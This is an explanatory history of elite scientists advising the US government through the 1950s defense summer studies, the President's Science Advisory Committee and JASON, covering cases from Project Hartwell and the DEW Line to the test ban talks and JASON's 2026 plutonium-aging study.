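# JASON and the President's Science Advisory Committee: elite scientists as part-time government advisers

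## What were JASON and the President's Science Advisory Committee?

JASON is a self-selecting group of scientists who have advised the United States government since 1960, chiefly on technical questions of national security. The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) advised presidents from 1957 to 1973, mainly on defense but also on science in general. Most members of both were part-time advisers who kept jobs elsewhere and worked for the government for some days or weeks a year. The summer study, an older arrangement than either, brings together a few dozen experts to work full-time for two or three months on one government problem.

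Physicists predominated in all three at first because of the Second World War. Most of them went home when the war ended, which created a difficulty for the government.

### Why the government wanted the physicists back

American physicists did their best-known war work at the Radiation Laboratory of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where they developed radar, and at Los Alamos in New Mexico, where they built the atomic bomb. The Radiation Laboratory had 3,500 employees at its peak in 1945. It closed on the last day of that year and most of its staff returned to academia, according to its successor, MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Los Alamos stayed open but quickly lost most of its staff. Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos* puts the number at 3,000 in wartime and about 1,000 by October 1945. Universities were offering large salaries to rebuild their own departments, and nobody had settled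 what the laboratory was now for. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, left, as did Hans Bethe and Enrico Fermi. Weapons work "languished" until the summer of 1946, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Postwar World*.

The White House did little to stay in touch with these scientists. Rigden (2007) writes in *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* that the armed services were eager for physicists' skills but policymakers ignored their views. In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Truman responded in 1950 by ordering work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, against the unanimous recommendation of the scientists on the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons. In June 1950 North Korea invaded the South. Within two years Congress had quadrupled the defense budget (Holbrow, 2006, *Scientists,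 security, and lessons from the cold war*), and there was suddenly far more military research than people to do it.

Money alone did not bring the physicists back. Suffolk University's *Prof. Kirtley F. Mather, February 19, 1950* (1950), a commentary, describes how the Atomic Energy Commission found it "extremely difficult" to mobilize scientists for the hydrogen bomb. Some who had doubts about the atomic bomb had worked on it only because Germany might build one first, and they felt no such pressure about the Soviet Union. Many others did not want to leave their laboratories and students.

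A third shock came on 4 October 1957, when the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The 84-kilogram satellite was harmless, but the rocket was worrying because one that could lift such a load could also carry a weapon to Western Europe and perhaps further.

### Four ways to get a scientist's help

By then officials had tried several ways of getting scientists' help. These differed in how much of a scientist's career they took up and in what the government had at the end.

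The most obvious option is a government job. A scientist in a department or agency has authority, sees the files every day and can follow a decision through. But the scientist stops doing research, at least for a while, and works for an employer with its own interests. Holbrow credits outside advisers with some objectivity because they did not have to compete for funds, status and power as agency staff did.

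Scientists at a contract laboratory are not on the government payroll, because a university or nonprofit runs the laboratory with government money. The University of California ran Los Alamos this way, and MIT later ran Lincoln Laboratory, which the air force funded to work on air defense. The government gets a permanent staff and working equipment, but the scientists still have to give years of full-time work to a military program, sometimes in a place few would choose. In February 1946, the water lines at Los Alamos froze for weeks, and trucks brought water up from the Rio Grande.

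A standing committee requires much less of its members, who meet occasionally over several years and otherwise carry on with their own work. They can look across many agencies and remember what those agencies promised last time. But they have little time for detailed analysis, and their influence depends heavily on whether anyone in office wants their advice.

The short study lasts a whole summer and suits problems that cut across disciplines. The first one needed physicists, metallurgists, aeronautical engineers and economists, a mixture that no single institution employed. Marvin and Weyl, two officials of the Office of Naval Research, estimated in *The Summer Study* (1966) that participants need about a month to get to know each other and the problem before they produce anything. They considered anything much under two months a severe handicap, and five months almost impossible for busy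 people. The cost was $100,000 to $150,000 a month if participants drew their regular pay. The format's weakness is that the team disperses once the report is finished, and somebody else has to act on it. This did not much worry Marvin and Weyl, because some participants would pursue the ideas themselves after going home.

Leading scientists of the time did not want everyone drafted into defense. In September 1951 the Science Advisory Committee, a new group within the Office of Defense Mobilization and the forerunner of PSAC, published guidance for universities. *Science and Mobilization* recommended that most academic research remain fundamental, because it produced new knowledge and trained students, but that the best-qualified people give part of their effort to defense. The committee favored leaves of fixed length, so that nobody stayed away too long and more people took a turn. It especially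 valued short, full-time studies of broad military problems, but wanted only a few of them because few people could do them well. Part-time advice was thus a way to ration scarce scientists as well as a concession to their preferences.

### The three arrangements

Summer studies began in 1948 with Project Lexington, in which about twenty scientists spent the summer near MIT assessing whether an aircraft could run on nuclear power. The practice spread quickly after the Korean War began. Marvin and Weyl counted 18 studies held by the Navy and at least a dozen by other sponsors up to 1966. The studies ranged in size from about a dozen people to more than a hundred, and Marvin and Weyl thought thirty to fifty was best. Some led to enormous projects, such as the Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of radar stations across the Arctic that came out of a 1952 study. Holbrow dates the decline of the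 scientists' influence to the 1960s, when politicians grew less willing to accept technical limits on policy and the armed services built up their own expertise.

PSAC began under another name and with much less influence. After the Korean War began, William Golden spoke with 150 people on Truman's behalf about how to organize the government's scientific work. The records are in the *William T. Golden papers* at the American Institute of Physics (AIP). In April 1951 Truman created the Science Advisory Committee, with eleven members, inside the Office of Defense Mobilization. In a letter to its first chairman, published by the Truman Library (1951), he asked for independent advice on the aims of the agencies doing defense research and on problems they were neglecting. He also made the committee a channel for the views of the scientific community. According to Rigden, Truman never used the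 committee, and its members nearly resigned together.

Sputnik changed the committee's position within weeks. President Eisenhower met its members on 15 October 1957. The chairman, the physicist I. I. Rabi, urged him to appoint a science adviser, and James Killian, the president of MIT, suggested a committee to support the adviser. Eisenhower agreed to both. Killian took the post on 7 November, and on 21 November, the date given in AIP's *United States. Science Advisory Committee*, Eisenhower moved the committee into the White House and added "President's" to its title. The old committee had in principle served the president too, but the new one had direct access to a president who wanted advice. That access depended on who was president. In 1973 Richard Nixon accepted the members' routine resignations and appointed no successors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office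 of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2017).

JASON has a lasting membership, like a committee, but its members do most of their work in an annual summer study. A group of physicists started it around the start of 1960, with Defense Department money, to bring in a generation younger than the wartime leaders. It had about 20 members in the early 1960s and more than 40 by the end of the decade. Members, known as Jasons, choose the new ones. JASON is named after the hero of Greek myth and is not an acronym, although people have invented several expansions for it.

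JASON never held PSAC's position as adviser to the president. Its main sponsor until 2002 was the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ARPA (later DARPA). A nonprofit organization holds JASON's contract and handles its administration. The Institute for Defense Analyses had this role first, followed by SRI and later MITRE. Holbrow considers JASON's contributions important, though smaller in scope and impact than those of the 1950s summer studies.

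### The same people in different rooms

These bodies drew on a very small group of people. Jerrold Zacharias, the MIT physicist who ran several of the most influential summer studies, recruited from a pool of around 200 scientists, officers, technologists and engineers whom he thought good enough. He also sat on the Science Advisory Committee from 1952 and served twice on PSAC. Lee DuBridge directed the wartime Rad Lab, helped lead a 1951 summer study at the California Institute of Technology, chaired the Science Advisory Committee for four years and later became Nixon's first science adviser. Donald Hornig led a Navy study of infrared detection in 1951, and by 1964 he was President Johnson's science adviser and chairman of PSAC.

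Jasons followed the same route. Marvin Goldberger, JASON's first chairman, joined PSAC in 1965. PSAC's printed 1966 membership list also includes two other Jasons, Sidney Drell and Gordon MacDonald. Herbert York, who had earlier been at ARPA, was vice chairman that year. The Jasons Richard Garwin, Charles Townes, Murray Gell-Mann and Val Fitch appear in the longer list of members in AIP's *United States. President's Science Advisory Committee*.

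The overlap helped because these scientists had worked together during the war, trusted one another's judgment and knew which officers and officials to call. A scientist who had spent a summer on submarine detection brought that knowledge to the White House without needing a briefing. The overlap also let the same few men develop an idea in a summer study and then support it from a committee seat, which drew criticism. Four physicists who pressed for Arctic radar in 1952 (Zacharias, Oppenheimer, Rabi and Charles Lauritsen) all belonged to the Science Advisory Committee that year. Supporters of the air force's bomber strategy accused them of meddling in policy, and an article in *Fortune* called them ZORC, as if they were a conspiracy.

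### Clearances, sponsors and classified reports

Almost everything these advisers did depended on a security clearance, which is official permission to see secret information. The government can refuse or withdraw a clearance. Everyone at a summer study held a high one, so they could discuss secret figures frankly. But clearances also restricted what advisers could say afterwards. The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 knew more about it than almost anyone, yet secrecy law prevented them from arguing their case to the public or even to Congress. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance after hearings in which his advice on air defense and battlefield nuclear weapons counted against him. Losing it ended his career as a government consultant.

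The sponsor is the government office that requests a study, pays for it and receives the report. The sponsor and scientists first agree on the terms of reference, a written statement of what the study must cover and what else it may cover. Practical limits can affect what they agree. When a Senate committee wanted JASON to assess research on how plutonium ages in nuclear weapons, the sponsor was the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after those weapons. In a letter to the Senate, the NNSA (2020) explained that the request was too broad for the 2019 summer study, so the agency, JASON and the committee's staff split it into two phases.

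Much of the resulting work appears in classified reports, which only people with the right clearance may read. This gives a sponsor considerable power over advice it dislikes. Holbrow writes that after one summer study in 1951, the air force refused to accept the report. All the copies were destroyed or disappeared into the Pentagon, and the participants could not tell outsiders what they had recommended.

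Sponsors can restrict unclassified documents as well. The executive summary of JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), dated 25 March 2026, has "Unclassified" in its title, but its cover limits distribution to the NNSA and its contractors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) says that the NNSA tried to withhold it from the public and that the full text came out only in August. Liang's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'* (2026) reports that the Jasons found the plutonium cores of US weapons to be "aging slowly", with no changes so far that cast doubt on their present performance. The Jasons also encouraged the NNSA to keep expanding its capacity to make new cores, in case problems appear later.

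About half of JASON's work is classified. Accounts of what such advisers achieved therefore rely on the reports that sponsors released and on what participants later chose to tell, and both probably overrepresent successes.

### Timeline

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1948 | Project Lexington, the first summer study |
| 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |
| 1950 | The Korean War begins |
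| 1951 | Truman creates the Science Advisory Committee |
| 1954 | Oppenheimer loses his security clearance |
| 1957 | Sputnik; Eisenhower turns the committee into PSAC |
| 1960 | JASON begins work |
| 1967 | Four Jasons report on the possible use of tactical nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia |
| 1973 | Nixon ends PSAC |
| 1976 | Congress creates the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy |
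| 2002 | DARPA stops sponsoring JASON; another Pentagon office takes over |
| 2019 | The Defense Department ends its JASON contract; the NNSA offers a new one |
| 2026 | JASON completes its study of plutonium aging |

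## How did the defense summer studies of the 1950s work?

Marvin and Weyl wrote the fullest description of the format in 1966. They took many of their rules from Jerrold Zacharias, who had led or helped to lead five summer studies. Their description is therefore an insiders' account of how a study ought to run, and several of the best-known studies did not follow its rules.

### From the question to the report

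A study started with terms of reference, which set out a core subject the participants had to address and a much larger area they could explore if they chose. If they added nothing to the understanding of the core subject, the study had failed. Zacharias thought it a mistake to make the whole area compulsory, because even a simple problem had more ramifications than anyone could cover in a summer. Ruling out the optional area was also a mistake. When people went back to old studies some years later and found conclusions that needed correcting, the cause was always a scope too narrow for the participants to compare their solution with competing ones.

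The next step is to form a steering group of at least five people. Marvin and Weyl wanted members who were original and did not all think alike, and a director with a strong personality who accepted that the group would matter more than he did. The group plans the work, recruits the participants and makes sure they arrive prepared. It sets the pace during the study, reviews the report and presents the results to the sponsor's senior officials.

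The participants should be generalists, meaning people who can start work on a problem they have never seen before. The steering group calls in specialists to testify and answer questions. Some participants should think mainly about the near future and others further ahead, and one or two especially independent people should keep the study's "conscience on the alert". No participant represents an employer, a military service or a discipline.

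The last rule mattered because the usual Pentagon committee did the opposite. Volmar (2019), in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, describes the Research and Development Board, whose job was to coordinate the research of the army, Navy and air force. It had about 200 part-time advisers from industry and universities, along with officers from each service. Its executive secretary complained in 1949 that the officers acted as "witnesses, attorneys for the defense, and judges" at once, and the civilians rarely contradicted officers who knew more of the details. In March 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked the board for all possible new ways to improve air defense. The board replied that most of the effort would have to go into improving existing equipment.

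Participants in a summer study worked day and night, seven days a week. They spent most of the first month getting started, so a two-month study had about one productive month and a three-month study about two. This helps explain why Marvin and Weyl preferred three-month studies.

The studies cost an estimated $100,000 to $150,000 a month for thirty to fifty participants, or about $3,000 to $3,300 per person. At that rate, a three-month study would have cost $300,000 to $450,000 in 1966 dollars.

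Marvin and Weyl did not regard the report as the main product. They warned that participants tend to start worrying about its form in the first or second week. The most useful reports had a short summary with firm recommendations and put the detail in appendices. The recommendations then had to get past a series of committees, each reviewing the previous one's conclusions, and the study's leaders needed stamina to see them through.

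Even a friendly sponsor like the Navy could lose track of the recommendations it received. In November 1959 the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's senior officer, complained that "the world is full of reports" and that people were overlooking many of their recommendations. He asked for a list of every recommendation and what the Navy had done about it. Half of the reports he gave as examples came from summer studies.

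These were the main studies of the period:

| Study | Date | Sponsor | Subject | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexington | Summer 1948 | Atomic Energy Commission and air force | Nuclear-powered aircraft | A development program that lasted until 1961 |
| Hartwell | July–August 1950 | Navy | Submarines and overseas transport | Listening network on the sea floor; fast cargo ships |
| Charles | 1951 | Air force | Air defense of the United States | Lincoln Laboratory |
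| Vista | 1951 | Air force or army (accounts differ) | Defense of Western Europe | The air force rejected the report |
| East River | Winter 1951–52 | Civil defense agency or army (accounts differ) | Civil defense | A call for hours of warning before an attack |
| Lincoln summer study | 1952 | Air force | Air defense | Distant Early Warning Line |
| Lamplight | October 1954–February 1955 | Navy or Defense Department (accounts differ) | The Navy's part in air defense | Computers to control the fleet's air defense |
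| Nobska | Summer 1956 | Navy | Nuclear submarines | Polaris missile submarines |

### Lexington and the narrow question

Zacharias learned the importance of scope from the first study, Lexington, at which he was deputy director. The sponsors wanted to know whether a nuclear-powered aircraft was technically feasible, and the participants concluded that it was. Holbrow reports that Walter Whitman, the MIT chemical engineer who directed the study, did not let them ask anything else, including whether other technologies might keep an aircraft in the air for as long. Their report's only hint of a practical difficulty was a remark that crashes might happen and that the crash site "will be uninhabitable". The air force pursued the idea until 1961.

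Marvin and Weyl judge the Lexington study more kindly. They think it stood up well to hindsight, except that nobody made a comparable forecast for conventional aircraft and rockets, which might have shown earlier what nuclear flight had to compete with. This is a large exception, because a nuclear aircraft was worth building only if it was better than the alternatives, and the study could not establish whether it was. Zacharias's pun on the name of the format, "Summer Studies and some are not," was about Lexington.

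### Hartwell and the wider question

Two years later the Navy asked MIT for a study of defenses against submarines. The Soviet submarine fleet was growing, and the new NATO alliance depended on supplies from the United States. Zacharias, who was to lead the study, thought the subject too narrow. He went to Washington and persuaded the Chief of Naval Operations to broaden it to the security of overseas transport. The study could then consider faster ships and quicker unloading as well as ways to sink submarines.

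Project Hartwell met at an MIT field station in Lexington from early July to the end of August 1950, with 33 full-time members. At the later estimate of $3,000 per person per month, two months of their time would have cost about $200,000. Zacharias set out the problem, divided the members into working groups and let them reshape it. The members were his peers, and the MIT physicist Albert Hill said that if Zacharias had written out instructions on the board more than once, "we would have thrown him out".

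The resulting *Report on Security of Overseas Transport* (1950), whose first volume has 266 pages, proposed a large network of listening devices on the ocean floor to find submarines. The network would use the deep sound channel, a recently discovered layer of the ocean in which sound travels very far. The report also proposed nuclear depth charges, and small nuclear bombs for attacking fortified submarine bases. It recommended a fast merchant fleet, harbors redesigned to load and unload ships quickly, and more basic research in oceanography.

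The Navy built the listening network, which became known as SOSUS, and the government began building the fast Mariner class of cargo ships. Marvin and Weyl also credit Hartwell with helping to bring about antisubmarine helicopters, radar designed to spot snorkels (the air-intake tubes of submerged submarines), and torpedoes that fly part of the way to their target.

Holbrow writes that the Navy adopted all the recommendations. Marvin and Weyl, who worked for the Navy, contradict this. They write that the Navy did not follow through on faster turnaround of transports, dispersed port facilities and stronger harbor defenses as it did on other ideas, in some cases even by 1966. Apart from the cargo ships, then, the Navy was slowest on the parts that Zacharias's wider question had added. Marvin and Weyl also say that Hartwell gave the cargo ships "the added margin of persuasion", which suggests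 that other people were already arguing for them.

The Navy had reasons to welcome the report. The cancellation of its large aircraft carrier program in 1949 had shut it out of strategic nuclear bombing, and Hartwell offered it another important job. Defense money was also about to become plentiful, because the Korean War had begun only days before the study.

### Charles and Lincoln Laboratory

After the first Soviet atomic test, the air force set up a small committee under the MIT physicist George Valley to work out how to defend the country against bombers. Stever (2002), who sat on the committee, recalls in *In War and Peace* that it met every Friday night. Its members soon found the job too big for part-time volunteers and recommended a full-time laboratory. Project Charles began as a check on that proposal.

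MIT agreed to run a laboratory on several conditions. The army and navy had to join the air force in supporting it, MIT would choose the director, and the laboratory would be off campus. The army and navy each paid one dollar for every ten from the air force. MIT also insisted that a larger group first examine the committee's recommendations and develop them in more detail. This study was Project Charles, directed by the physicist Wheeler Loomis with Zacharias as his deputy.

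Volmar counts 27 members and says they finished in August 1951, which fits the date of their final report, 1 August. Stever says the study ended in January 1952, but he gives the same month for the end of Valley's committee and may have confused the two.

Holbrow credits Charles with the recommendation that led to Lincoln Laboratory, but according to Stever, Valley's committee had already made it. Charles added a broader look at the problem, and several of its participants went on to work at the laboratory. Valley found the process exasperating and joked that the anthropologist Margaret Mead could have written a book about it called "Growing Up Among the Physicists". Stever partly agreed but thought the study had achieved its purpose.

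The laboratory worked on SAGE, a system that fed data from a network of radars into computers so that operators could track bombers and direct fighters to them. SAGE grew out of Whirlwind, an MIT computer project that produced magnetic-core memory. Many of the people who built the American computer industry got their training on SAGE.

As a defense, SAGE was much less successful. Volmar reports that in 1955 the air force planned 46 computer centers at a cost of $1.16 billion. It completed 22, and by the time one of them opened in Ontario in 1963, the air force had already closed five others. The mass bomber raids that SAGE was meant to stop had become unlikely because the Soviet Union had put its money into missiles.

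Volmar blames some of the trouble on weak oversight. The contracts for Charles and Lincoln went through the air force's own research laboratories in Cambridge, which could not properly supervise such large sums. As a result, one of the biggest military programs in American history ran for several years without an effective supervisor outside the group that had promoted it. That group was small. Of the six members of a board that reviewed the future of the Cambridge laboratories in 1949, three directed laboratories there and another was Loomis, who led Charles two years later. Many of the participants in Charles came from the same few institutions and had similar ideas about what the air force should fund, even if they represented only themselves.

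### What the Navy got from later studies

The Navy kept using the format. Lamplight, which Zacharias led, examined the Navy's part in air defense. It was called a summer study but ran for five months over a winter, with 87 full-time participants, far more than Marvin and Weyl recommended. It changed the Navy's whole electronics program. Marvin and Weyl trace results to it that include the computer systems that controlled the fleet's air defense.

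They considered Nobska the best example of what a summer study could do. It dealt with the threats and opportunities of nuclear submarines. Participants realized that solid-fuel missiles fired from a submarine could carry large enough warheads in sufficient numbers, and that ships' navigation was already good enough to aim them. They very quickly worked out the main features of the Polaris submarine. Holbrow dates the study to 1957, but 1956 is more likely because Marvin and Weyl give that year repeatedly and place a different Navy study, Monte, in the summer of 1957.

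When Nobska began, a Navy analysis group was already working out what missile submarines would mean for operations. The study had less influence when its recommendations were less exciting. The Navy ignored its warnings that low-frequency sonar needed more work for another two years. Nobody grasped how hard it would be to send orders to the submarines until they were about to deploy.

The record on sea mines was worse. When the Navy reviewed Monte in 1962, it found that the main conclusions were still valid but that there had been little progress except in sonar. The Navy liked summer studies and did not dispute Monte's findings, but a summer study could not make its sponsor carry out even good recommendations.

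A study could also be useful by discouraging work. In 1959 the physicists of Project Sorrento examined ways to detect submarines without sound. They found that the effects they understood were at least a hundred times too weak. Other effects might have been strong enough, but the physicists did not understand them.

By the 1960s the armed services could do more of this work themselves. The Navy staffed Seabed, its large 1964 study of future missile forces at sea, mostly with people from its own establishments.

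### How the air force buried Vista

The air force was a more difficult sponsor because its position depended on one strategy. The Strategic Air Command, its force of nuclear bombers, was supposed to deter war by threatening massive retaliation. Air force leaders fought anything that might take money or bomb material from the command. Some of the physicists joined summer studies because they wanted an alternative to massive retaliation.

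The two sides clashed over Vista, a study that Caltech ran in Pasadena in 1951 on how to defend Europe against larger Soviet forces. The participants proposed giving the army tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. The air force objected that these would use up uranium and plutonium that the Strategic Air Command needed. Its officers were furious when they learned that Oppenheimer had advised on this part of the study, since they already suspected him of trying to weaken the bomber force. The air force refused to accept Vista's report and suppressed it.

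It is not clear who sponsored Vista. Holbrow says the air force did, while Marvin and Weyl describe it as the army's first major summer study. The two services may have sponsored it together, since the air force could hardly have refused a report that was not addressed to it, and the army had the most to gain from the recommendations.

The air force kept the proposals away from civilian policymakers at the time but did not stop them for good. Holbrow lists tactical nuclear weapons for the army and better air support for troops among Vista's outcomes. The study's broader case for being able to fight limited wars had less influence. General Maxwell Taylor was still making the same argument in a book eight years later, and Marvin and Weyl saw no significant change in between.

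Holbrow suggests that a modern summer study might run outside the government on private money, so that the government could not use secrecy to suppress its findings, as it did with Vista. But the participants might then lose access to the secret information that made the original studies valuable.

### How the radar line got past the air force

The air force was just as reluctant to build an extensive air defense. Its leaders expected 70 percent of Soviet bombers to get through the existing system and did not believe that technology could improve this much. Holbrow concedes that their doubts had some merit. They also feared that a large radar program would take money from their own bombers.

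Accounts differ on which study first proposed a line of radar stations across the Arctic. Marvin and Weyl credit Project Charles, in 1951. Holbrow credits the study that Zacharias led at Lincoln Laboratory in the summer of 1952, but adds that it expanded on ideas from Project Charles. Most likely, the idea came from Project Charles and the 1952 group turned it into a detailed proposal.

East River, a study of civil defense held between the two, concluded that civil defense could help only if people had several hours' warning of an attack, which meant putting radar in the Arctic. Rabi took part, as did Lloyd Berkner, a radio physicist who became the line's most persuasive supporter. The physicists thought the stations had become practical because of the recent discovery that radio waves reflected from a layer of the upper atmosphere could carry messages reliably over long distances, even in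 the far north.

The planning shows why Zacharias wanted generalists. For much of the year, only aircraft could reach the stations, so every extra person was expensive. A member of Lincoln Laboratory remarked that many military installations needed cooks for the drivers and drivers for the cooks. To avoid this, the scientists invented automatic devices the military did not yet have, so that one man could watch the radar, handle communications and do his own chores. They then had to work out how to make living there bearable.

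Zacharias arranged the 1952 study with the support of Oppenheimer, Rabi, Lauritsen and Berkner, who were already convinced that air defense could work, so it was not a neutral inquiry. In Holbrow's sympathetic account, the participants "worked hard to generate convincing evidence" for that view. They recommended building test stations at once.

This time the air force could not suppress the report. Some of its own officers were responsible for defending the United States and wanted the radar. The public was also likely to welcome a defense against atomic attack, and it had already heard about the dispute. In May 1952 the newspaper columnists Joseph and Stewart Alsop had written that a useful defense was possible and that the air force opposed it.

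Berkner then bypassed the air force, the study's sponsor, and took the group's ideas to the State Department and the National Security Resources Board. The report reached the National Security Council before the air force received it. On 31 December 1952, with three weeks left in office, Truman ordered the construction of prototype stations. Zacharias later said that air defense was sold to Truman "over the dead body of the air force". Eisenhower confirmed Truman's order.

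The Distant Early Warning Line began operating in July 1957, with 58 stations along 3,000 miles of northern Alaska and Canada. Twenty-five men had died building it. One estimate puts its lifetime cost at $7 billion in 2004 dollars. Some of its supporters thought it made nuclear war less likely, because a country with good defenses would feel less pressure to strike first. But the line was designed to detect bombers, and less than three months later the Soviet Union used a modified ballistic missile to launch Sputnik.

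### What it cost the scientists

The scientists made enemies by going around the air force. Air force leaders gave the journalist Charles Murphy information for the unsigned *Fortune* article of May 1953, which accused the four "ZORC" physicists and Berkner of hijacking the 1952 study to weaken the country's offensive forces. The air force also excluded Oppenheimer from all its advisory panels and all the classified information it controlled.

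At the hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance in the spring of 1954, all four men faced close and hostile questions about their part in Vista and the 1952 study. Polenberg's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002) reprints testimony from David Griggs, a geophysicist who had been the air force's chief scientist at the height of the radar dispute. Griggs testified that a member of the group had come up with the letters ZORC. If he was right, the name began among the scientists, but he was a witness against Oppenheimer and had been on the other side of the dispute.

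Another witness, the air force general Roscoe Wilson, argued that the Soviet leaders could not risk losing their home base and that it was "vulnerable only to attack by air power". His argument supported the bomber strategy but had little to do with whether Oppenheimer could keep a secret. The hearing also went into Oppenheimer's past Communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, so it is hard to say how much the summer studies mattered. Holbrow thinks resentment of scientists who tried to influence policy played a significant role.

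The Atomic Energy Commission published a transcript that June but kept parts of it secret. The Energy Department has since released the whole text, as the Federation of American Scientists reported in *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full*. East Carolina University's *New Evidence in the Case of J. Robert Oppenheimer* dates the release to October 2014 and quotes a *New York Times* report that scholars found "no damning evidence against him" in the new material and thought it tended to clear him.

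The four men fared differently. Oppenheimer's advisory career was over, but Zacharias was running Lamplight by October 1954, and Rabi was chairing the Science Advisory Committee by 1957. Eisenhower borrowed the summer study format in 1954 for the Technological Capabilities Panel, a study of the danger of a Soviet surprise attack.

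## What did the President's Science Advisory Committee change, and why was it abolished?

PSAC had eighteen members, who served staggered four-year terms and met in Washington for two days each month. The president's full-time science adviser chaired it. Together, the members spent 432 days a year at these meetings, fewer than two full-time officials work.

Committee members also supervised panels on particular subjects, which let the committee cover far more ground. In their book on the advisory system, *Advice and Dissent* (1974), the physicists Primack and von Hippel write that several hundred scientists served on the panels. The science adviser also had a full-time staff that included about a dozen scientists. In *Issues in High-Level Science Advising*, Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist and PSAC member, describes the committee as a "transducer" between the specialists on the panels and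 the generalists in politics. He thought its specialized knowledge was not its most important contribution.

In 1962 Kennedy turned the staff into a separate Office of Science and Technology, with the science adviser as its director. As adviser, he could refuse to tell Congress what he had said to the president, but as director he had to answer its questions about federal science programs. This double role later became the central issue in a lawsuit.

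PSAC was useful to presidents mainly because it gave them technical advice from outside the agencies that were seeking funding. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, told Congress in 1974 that earlier presidents had been "more or less a captive of the system" because they could get expert information on a program only from the agency responsible for it. Kennedy once told a reporter that Wiesner's job was to keep the government from "going all one way".

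### Why access to the president mattered

The committee that Truman created in 1951 had equally good members but achieved very little. Even under Eisenhower it could do little at first. Early in 1957 the secretary of defense cut support for basic research by 10 percent, and the Air Force and Navy were preparing to cancel 600 research projects. Rabi raised this with the White House. According to Rigden, Eisenhower sympathized but did nothing.

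The committee's one great success in those years was the Technological Capabilities Panel, a study of surprise attack that Eisenhower had requested. Killian led some forty scientists and engineers, who reported in February 1955. They urged the government to give long-range ballistic missiles the highest priority and to develop a shorter-range missile that ships could carry. Eisenhower made the long-range missile a top national priority that September. A group under Edwin Land, the head of Polaroid, had backed a spy plane that could fly above Soviet air defenses. Eisenhower approved this plane, the U-2, before the panel finished its report. Killian told Congress in 1974 that the panel had "a very great effect" on national security policy. He was judging his own work, but the missile and U-2 decisions support his claim.

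After Sputnik this kind of access became routine. The president now asked for PSAC's advice and received it before he decided. In November 1957, for example, the army proposed to deploy a defense against ballistic missiles within three years for $6.7 billion. Eisenhower consulted PSAC and refused because the technology was inadequate. Better members cannot explain the change, since Rabi, Killian, Wiesner and James Fisk of Bell Laboratories all sat on both the old committee and the new one.

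PSAC also changed how the government was organized. It helped create NASA, the civilian space agency, and a new Pentagon post, the director of defense research and engineering, who supervised the armed services' research. George Kistiakowsky, a chemist and Eisenhower's second science adviser, gives these examples in *Presidential Science Advising* (1974). He also describes how a PSAC panel made the army change the targets for testing an antimissile weapon. The army wanted to use its own short-range Jupiter rockets, which came from the army secretary's home state. The panel recommended the air force's intercontinental missiles and prevailed despite the secretary's intense objections.

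### The test ban talks

Eisenhower had been interested in a ban on nuclear tests since 1955. That June he discussed it with Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence. All three opposed a ban, and Teller said that stopping tests would be "a crime against humanity".

PSAC gave the president a different opinion. Killian appointed a panel under Hans Bethe to determine whether the United States could detect Soviet tests in the atmosphere, how the two countries' nuclear strength compared, and what a test ban would do to the American weapons laboratories. In March 1958 Bethe's report went to the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and defense policy. PSAC then assessed the report and recommended in principle that testing end, with one member voting against. It also proposed talks with the Soviet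 Union about monitoring. Killian, Rabi and Bethe told Eisenhower that American weapons were better than Soviet ones and that a ban would preserve that lead.

Testing stopped while the two sides negotiated. In 1959 the air force and the Atomic Energy Commission pressed to resume it, which would have ended the talks. Another study convinced Eisenhower that their case was weak. The talks suffered badly in May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down a U-2, the spy plane that the Technological Capabilities Panel had supported. Eisenhower left office without a treaty. Kennedy obtained a partial one in 1963, which still allowed underground tests. Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, credits Wiesner with a key role in its ratification.

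By 1957 Eisenhower already wanted a nuclear test ban. The scientists' contribution was to give him technical grounds for resisting his own agencies. He could not easily have found these grounds himself, because almost everyone else with the necessary secret information worked for an organization that tested weapons or wanted them.

### The Moon

In 1960 Eisenhower asked how much it would cost and how long it would take to land a man on the Moon. With NASA's help, a PSAC panel made a fairly detailed estimate that put the cost at $30 billion. Eisenhower rejected the project at once. Kennedy saw the report late that year and was also unenthusiastic. In January 1961 a group led by Wiesner warned Kennedy against putting so much emphasis on human spaceflight.

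Kennedy changed his mind in the spring, after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth and a US-backed invasion of Cuba failed. Kistiakowsky believed that Kennedy wanted a spectacular American project to attract public attention. The panel's estimate was quite close to what the landings eventually cost, so Kennedy knew roughly how much he would be spending, but he valued the landings more highly than his scientists did.

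### Pesticides and pollution

PSAC did much more civilian work under Kennedy. In her 1962 book *Silent Spring*, the biologist Rachel Carson warned that DDT and similar chemicals were poisoning wildlife and might be harming people. The chemical industry attacked the book, and Kennedy asked his science adviser to investigate. In May 1963 a PSAC panel published *Use of Pesticides*, which credited Carson with alerting the public and recommended eventually eliminating persistent toxic pesticides. The report gave her case official support, but the government did not ban most uses of DDT until 1972.

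A second panel published *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* in 1965. It covered many problems, including sewage, lead and polluted soil. An appendix warned that burning coal, oil and gas was adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, and that the level could rise by about a quarter by 2000, which might be enough to change the climate measurably. The warning was correct but led to no program to limit the burning of these fuels.

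Wiesner thought such problems lacked a "clearly-defined clientele" in the agencies or in Congress. A report on missiles went to a department that would decide whether to build them, but nobody in particular was waiting for a report on pollution. His own office had studied energy at length without finding anyone in the government who could act on the results.

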